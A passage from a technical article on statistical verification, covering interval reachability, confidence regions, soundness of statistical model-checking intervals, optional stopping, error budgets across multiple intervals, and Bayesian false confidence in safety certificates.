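Let the tank's concentration x follow x′ = −θx and start at 1, with θ between 0.45 and 0.55 and a step of 0.1 hours. The guess B = [0.94, 1] passes the check because the calculation returns [0.945, 1], which lies inside B. A first-order expansion with its remainder then bounds the concentration at the end of the step between 0.9459 and 0.9566. The true range is 0.9465 to 0.9560.

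The excess can accumulate over many steps. For example, suppose θ = 0.5 and the starting concentration is between 0.9 and 1. If the program computes each 0.1-hour step as x − 0.05x, it treats the two occurrences of x as independent, so the interval becomes 5% wider at each step. After ten hours its width is 13, although the true width is below 0.001. Writing the step as 0.95x removes the problem here. For larger systems, programs track how the state depends on the initial values and parameters instead of storing only a box.

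The program should also treat θ as constant over time. A spring with any constant stiffness between 0.9 and 1.1 oscillates within fixed limits, but if the stiffness may vary over time within that range, well-timed changes can make the oscillation grow without bound. A verifier that allows such changes is still sound, but it may fail to prove a safety limit that holds for every constant stiffness. Cutting the parameter region into smaller boxes and integrating each one separately also reduces the excess, but the amount of computation again multiplies with each added parameter.

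Random simulation avoids these drawbacks but does not enclose the reachable set. A set that captures 99% of simulated endpoints can still miss a thin, distant part of the reachable set where the system is unsafe. In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) prove that the number of randomly started trajectories needed to recover the whole set to a given accuracy grows exponentially with both the number of state variables and the time horizon. Suppose the permitted error is a tenth of the starting set's radius, the confidence is 95%, and the system can pull nearby trajectories apart by a factor of up to 2.7. Their lower bound for the hardest such systems is about 210 trajectories with two state variables and 7 million with six. In their experiments, choosing the starting states more carefully reduced the number of trajectories needed, but it still grew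 with the number of state variables.

### Optimising the safety quantity over the region

If safety depends on a single number, such as a peak concentration or the strength of a part, the engineer can compute its smallest and largest values over the region. If the region contains θ*, the true value lies between them. The engineer can certify a part as strong enough if its smallest strength over the region exceeds the requirement.

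Stanley, Spaeth and colleagues (2025), in *Bond strength uncertainty quantification via confidence intervals for nondestructive evaluation*, develop this approach for glued joints in composite aircraft parts. Their ultrasonic model has five unknowns, including the stiffness of the bond, and the quantity of interest is the logarithm of that stiffness. They start from the region

‖y − f(θ)‖² ≤ σ²χ²,

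where χ² is the 95% quantile of the chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom. This region is exact for normal errors with known σ, but it can be large. With 100 measurements and five parameters in a nearly linear model, it is typically about 1.6 times as wide as the usual ellipsoid. Optimising over it can also be difficult.

Stanley and colleagues therefore linearise the model at the best fit, estimate σ from the residuals and use a threshold based on the F distribution. This makes the optimisation convex, but they acknowledge having no proof of finite-sample coverage for this version. In simulations, its intervals had better coverage and were shorter than standard least-squares intervals when the noise was high or a nuisance parameter was close to its limit.

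A second step converts stiffness into strength. Earlier tests on other specimens give a regression line with a confidence band, and the strength interval runs from the lowest to the highest point of the band over the stiffness interval. If the two data sets are independent and the error rates are γ for the stiffness interval and η for the band, the combined coverage is at least (1 − γ)(1 − η). For example, γ = 4.5% and η = 0.5% give an overall level of at least 95%. The band covers only the regression line. If the scatter around the line is not just measurement error, and joints of equal stiffness really differ in strength, an individual joint can be weaker than the lower end of the strength interval.

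A local optimum is dangerous in this final optimisation, unlike in the fit for a likelihood-ratio region. If a joint must withstand 20 units of load and its smallest strength over the region is 18, a local search that stops at 21 would lead the engineer to certify the joint wrongly. The certificate needs a proven lower bound on the minimum, which branch and bound or a convex problem can provide. If a global solver runs out of time, the engineer can still use its proven bound, but not the best value it has found.

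In a published Mars rover example, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker use a finite-sample parameter region to prove a bound on performance. Their region is already a polygon with explicit edges. A nonlinear differential-equation model needs the additional steps of enclosing both the parameter region and the reachable states.

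## What else can void the guarantee between the data and the certificate?

A confidence region with a valid proof can still lead to too many false certificates. The software may compute a different interval from the one in the proof, the engineer may stop collecting data when the results look favorable, or several error rates may add up unnoticed. Such problems are well documented in statistical model checking.

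### The intervals that tools compute

A statistical model checker runs random simulations of a system and reports an interval for the probability p that a run meets a requirement. Budde and colleagues looked up the default methods of eleven tools and checked which are sound, meaning valid for every p. Some tools support only one of the two settings in the table:

| Default method | Tools, number of runs fixed | Tools, precision fixed | Proved sound? |
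|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 3 | 5 | no |
| Chen's method | 0 | 2 | no, but no failures found |
| Clopper–Pearson | 2 | 1 | only if the number of runs is fixed |
| Okamoto bound | 3 | 2 | yes |

After k runs with a share p̂ of successes, the Okamoto interval at confidence level 1 − δ is p̂ ± √(ln(2/δ)/(2k)). With 50 runs at the 90% level, this is p̂ ± 0.17, and the coverage is above 98% for every p. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which is also valid here, has a half-width of at most about 0.12. For a half-width of 0.01 at the 95% level, the Okamoto interval requires 18,445 runs and the Clopper–Pearson interval at most 9,701.

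Budde and colleagues also tested intervals for averages, such as a system's mean energy use. For each of 44 benchmark problems, they computed a nominal 95% interval 5,000 times. With 1,000 runs per interval, the normal approximation's coverage was significantly too low on 10 problems and fell as low as 90.8%. When the tool instead added runs until the interval was narrow enough, coverage was significantly too low on 16 problems and fell as low as 72.3%. Hoeffding's inequality, the sound alternative for a fixed precision, ran out of time on 39 of the 44 problems.

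Rare events make the normal approximation much worse. In one small model, a path that occurs about once in 1,000 runs accounts for the average. A set of 500 runs misses this path 61% of the time, and the nominal 95% interval contains the true average 39% of the time.

Budde and colleagues recommend Clopper–Pearson for probabilities, and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality for averages with known limits and a fixed number of runs, k. Under this inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the observed share of runs below any threshold is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2k)) of the true probability, for all thresholds at once. To get a lower limit for the average, the tool takes a share of the largest results equal to this margin and replaces them with the smallest possible value. For the upper limit, it replaces the same share of the smallest results with the largest possible value, so the maximum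 must be known.

A proof does not guarantee a program's results if the program uses a different method from the one in the proof. *AgentAssay* (2026), a tool for testing AI agents, proves that its rate of false passes is at most α by using the Clopper–Pearson interval, but the tool uses the Wilson interval, which relies on a normal approximation. After five passes in five trials, the lower end of the 95% interval is 0.478 for Clopper–Pearson and 0.566 for Wilson. Suppose the required pass rate is 0.565 and the agent's true rate is 0.56. The agent should fail, but it passes all five trials 5.5% of the time, and the Wilson lower bound then exceeds the required rate. This is only slightly more than 5%, but the theorem rules out any excess.

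### Collecting data until the proof succeeds

Even Clopper–Pearson intervals lose their guarantee if the tool keeps adding runs until the interval is narrow enough, because the width depends on the results so far. Budde and colleagues calculated that, for a half-width of 0.05 at the 90% level, the coverage of this rule is below 90% for some values of p. Fixing the number of runs in advance avoids the problem, and 290 runs are enough for this precision for any p.

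Stopping when a proof succeeds can do more damage, since the engineer then stops when the data look favourable. Suppose the tank's true removal rate is just above 3, and the engineer wants to certify that θ ≤ 3 from measurements after two hours with σ = 0.1. With a fixed number of measurements, the exact 95% interval gives a false certificate in 2.5% of data sets, if the verifier rejects empty intervals. Suppose instead that the engineer starts with four measurements and adds four more whenever the proof fails. The probability of a false certificate is then about 7% within five attempts and 10% within ten. With no limit on attempts, it approaches 100% as the true rate approaches 3, because the error of an average eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of its standard error, by the law of the iterated logarithm.

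*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) proves that the usual intervals, including Clopper–Pearson, are certain to exclude p at some point if they are recomputed after each run, for some p and every small enough δ. Most earlier algorithms for estimating unknown Markov decision processes repeat a cycle of sampling and checking, and use the full error rate δ in every cycle. Their published proofs are invalid because they assume that only the last interval matters, since the algorithm reports only that one. The algorithm selects this interval for being narrow, which can make it wrong more often than an interval at a fixed time. Kueffner and colleagues could not find an existing implementation that fails reliably, but the implementations use Hoeffding's bound, which is so wide that it may hide the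 mistake.

*Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (2025) uses the same reasoning. Its procedure draws samples until the Clopper–Pearson confidence level reaches a target, and the paper states that the conclusion then has at least that confidence. If a rule of this kind is used to decide whether p is above or below one half, and p is exactly one half, the rule eventually stops and by symmetry is equally likely to stop on either side. If p is very slightly below one half, the rule therefore gives the wrong answer almost half the time, whatever the target.

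*Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) describes a partial remedy, which is to increase the initial sample so that premature stopping becomes less likely. Two other remedies restore the guarantee:

- The engineer divides δ among the attempts in advance. Attempt i could get δ/(i(i + 1)), which for δ = 5% means 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on. These shares never add up to more than 5%.
- The engineer uses a confidence sequence, which is valid at every stopping time.

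In Kueffner and colleagues' experiments, their tool based on confidence sequences needed on average one-fiftieth as many samples as the previous best tools, so correcting the statistics need not require more data.

### Redesigning after a failed proof

If a proof fails, the engineer can redesign the controller and try again with the same parameter region without adding risk, because the region's coverage does not depend on the controller.

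If the engineer computes five valid 95% regions from the same data by five methods and keeps whichever one gives a proof, the bound on the probability of a false certificate rises from 5% to 25%.

Choosing a model after seeing the data can also void the guarantee. Suppose the engineer lists three candidate models of the tank before seeing the data, and one of them is true. The engineer can prove the property over every model's 95% region without correcting for the number of models, because the certificate can be false only if the true model's region misses the true parameters. If the engineer instead proves the property only for the model that fits best, that model may be wrong, and δ no longer limits the risk of a false certificate. An engineer who thinks of a new model only after looking at the data needs fresh data for its region.

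Data can be reused less freely when testing the controller itself than when computing a parameter region. If a controller completes 59 independent runs without a failure, the engineer can state with 95% confidence that it fails in less than 5% of runs. But if it fails several times and the engineer repairs it to handle exactly those disturbances, it will pass a replay of the same 59 runs however often it fails under other disturbances, so the replay doesn't support the 5% bound. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) states the rule for filters meant to catch nearly all relevant items. The analyst may use a failed audit's results to improve the filter, but must certify the new version on fresh data or with a sequential method chosen beforehand.

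Testing controllers until one passes can also void the guarantee, even if each test uses fresh data. A controller that fails in 6% of runs has a 2.6% chance of completing 59 runs without failure. If an engineer tests 20 such controllers, each on its own runs, the chance that at least one passes is 41%.

Li and Chen (2026), in *Reusing Statistical Guarantees Under Change*, account for this by assigning each experiment a share of δ before its new data arrive. The shares must sum to at most δ. The engineer may then base any number of claims on these experiments, even claims chosen after seeing the results. Deleting an experiment does not free its share for reuse.

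They also refute a published theorem that allowed an analyst to switch to a new prior after seeing data and keep the evidence accumulated so far. In their counterexample, each of 256 hypotheses has an evidence score that starts at 1 and has an expected value of 1. A random draw then raises one score to about 255.7 and lowers the others to 0.001. An analyst who switches to the hypothesis with the highest score always ends up with about 255.7, but under the theorem the probability of a score above 120 would be at most 5%. Dividing the score by its value at the time of the switch restores a valid bound.

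### Ten intervals and one error budget

Fitting programs usually report a separate 95% interval for each parameter. With ten parameters, the box formed by these intervals is only guaranteed to contain θ* with probability at least 50%, because the intervals can miss on different data sets, in which case their ten 5% error rates add up to 50%. If the misses are independent, the probability is about 60%. To guarantee 95% for the whole box, each interval needs a confidence level of 99.5%.

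For normal estimates, this makes each interval 43% wider, extending 2.81 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96. The joint 95% ellipsoid extends 4.28 standard errors in each direction. If the estimates are uncorrelated, the ellipsoid has only about a sixth of the box's volume, but the box gives tighter limits on any single parameter. A verifier can use either region, or their intersection if each is constructed using half of δ.

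*Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (2021) describes verification that starts with one interval for each parameter of a Markov chain, and realistic models can have thousands of parameters. In *What Are the Odds?* (2024), Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft divide a single δ among all the transition probabilities of a model. With Hoeffding's bound, dividing a δ of 5% among 10,000 probabilities makes each interval only 87% wider than an unadjusted one. They also use the model's structure to find transitions that need a smaller share of δ or none at all. This and better intervals reduced the number of samples by a factor of up to 100.

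The same allowance for error has to cover every region in a safety argument. Suppose one experiment gives a 95% region for the removal rate, another gives a 95% interval for the pump speed, and a third gives a 95% upper limit on the sensor noise. A certificate that relies on all three can be false with a probability of up to 15%. Proving more properties over the same three regions does not raise this bound.

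If an operator has 100 tanks, each with its own data and its own 95% region, about five regions will miss the true parameters on average. Each certificate still has its guarantee, but a claim that all 100 tanks are safe needs regions at the 99.95% level to limit the chance of any miss to at most 5%.

### Bayesian credible regions

A 95% credible region contains 95% of the posterior probability, where the posterior is the prior updated with the data. Its coverage is guaranteed only on average over the prior, so its coverage at particular values of θ* can be much lower than 95%.

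For example, suppose a manufacturer's components have failure rates p that average 1%, and the analyst describes them with a prior whose density is proportional to (1 − p)⁹⁸. After 50 tests of one component, the analyst computes an upper limit that exceeds p with posterior probability 95%. Averaged over all the manufacturer's components, this limit is correct 95% of the time. For a component with p = 5%, it is correct only 46% of the time, because the prior keeps the limit below 5% unless at least three tests fail. Only about one component in 160 has a failure rate of 5% or more. A buyer of thousands of components may reasonably accept this, but a safety engineer who worries about the bad ones may not.

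Bayesian verification methods often do not compute a confidence region. In *Data-driven and Model-based Verification*, Haesaert, Van den Hof and Abate (2015) compute the set of parameters for which the property holds, then use the posterior probability of that set as their confidence in the property. They argue that this makes efficient use of prior knowledge and lets the engineer verify a system under inputs that differ from those in the experiment. The method also summarises the evidence in one number, even when a proof over a whole confidence region would fail.

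In their case study, they check whether the output of a linear system with two unknown coefficients stays between −0.5 and 0.5 for five steps. With a uniform prior, the initial confidence that it does was 1.65%. They then simulated 100 experiments with 200 measurements each for six true systems. The average confidence was between 49% and 73% for the four safe systems, and 34% and 35% for the two unsafe ones, whose output can reach 0.57. The confidence was therefore higher for safe systems on average, but it was far from decisive at this sample size.

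*Bayesian Verification of Chemical Reaction Networks* (2020) applies the same idea to random chemical reactions. *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (2025) is closer to verification over a region. It requires a controller's safety condition to hold for every model in a credible set, and the resulting guarantee is a posterior probability.

A high posterior probability of safety can be seriously misleading when the data are poor. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, study the risk that two satellites collide. Let R be their combined radius and S the standard deviation of their estimated separation in each of two directions. Even if the best estimate is a direct hit, the posterior probability of a collision is only

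1 − exp(−R²/(2S²)),

which is 0.5% for S = 10R. The analyst therefore always finds that the satellites are at least 99.5% safe, even when they are on a collision course. Balch and colleagues say that uncertainties this large are the rule in practice.

The false confidence theorem shows that most posterior distributions in common use almost always give a high probability to some false statement. For any true θ*, one such statement is that the parameter lies outside some tiny neighbourhood of θ*. This matters only if someone cares about such a statement, as a satellite operator does.

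The credible region itself is valid here. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) notes that in a simple version of this problem with a flat prior, the posterior is also a confidence distribution. The 95% credible disc for the separation is therefore an exact 95% confidence region. If the operator declares the satellites safe only when no point in the disc corresponds to a collision, the operator will miss at most 5% of real collision courses. Balch and colleagues likewise show that operators can limit the risk to a chosen level by manoeuvring whenever the satellites' uncertainty ellipsoids overlap.

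A stricter threshold for the posterior probability helps, but less as S grows relative to R. A NASA team treats an encounter as high risk if the collision probability exceeds 0.044%. This threshold catches 91% of head-on collisions when S = 10R and 65% when S = 20R, but none when S is more than about 34R.

Credible regions usually approach confidence regions as data accumulate, but this guarantee is again asymptotic. Computing the posterior can add another approximation. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) points out that samples from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard method, follow the posterior only asymptotically. An engineer who wants to use prior knowledge and keep coverage at every θ* can use the region from likelihood mixing instead.

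### How many certificates are false

Although δ limits the share of unsafe systems that get a certificate, a much larger share of the certificates can be false. Suppose 90 of 100 systems are unsafe, and a sound procedure with δ = 5% certifies half of the safe ones. On average, it may then issue 4.5 false certificates and 5 true ones, so about 47% of its certificates would be false.

In general, if a share u of all systems is unsafe and the procedure certifies a share w of the safe ones, the share of false certificates can be as high as

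uδ / (uδ + (1 − u)w).

For w = 50%, this gives:

| Systems that are unsafe | False certificates, δ = 5% | False certificates, δ = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 47% | 8.3% |

A smaller δ also enlarges the region, so keeping w at 50% generally takes more data.

A Bayesian rule that certifies a system when its posterior probability of safety is at least 95% instead limits the fraction of certificates that are false. That fraction is at most 5% if the prior matches the real population of systems. But if unsafe systems are rare enough, the rule may certify all of them, as in the satellite example. The guarantee given by the region's δ holds however common unsafe systems are, but calculating how likely a particular certificate is to be false requires knowing how common they are.
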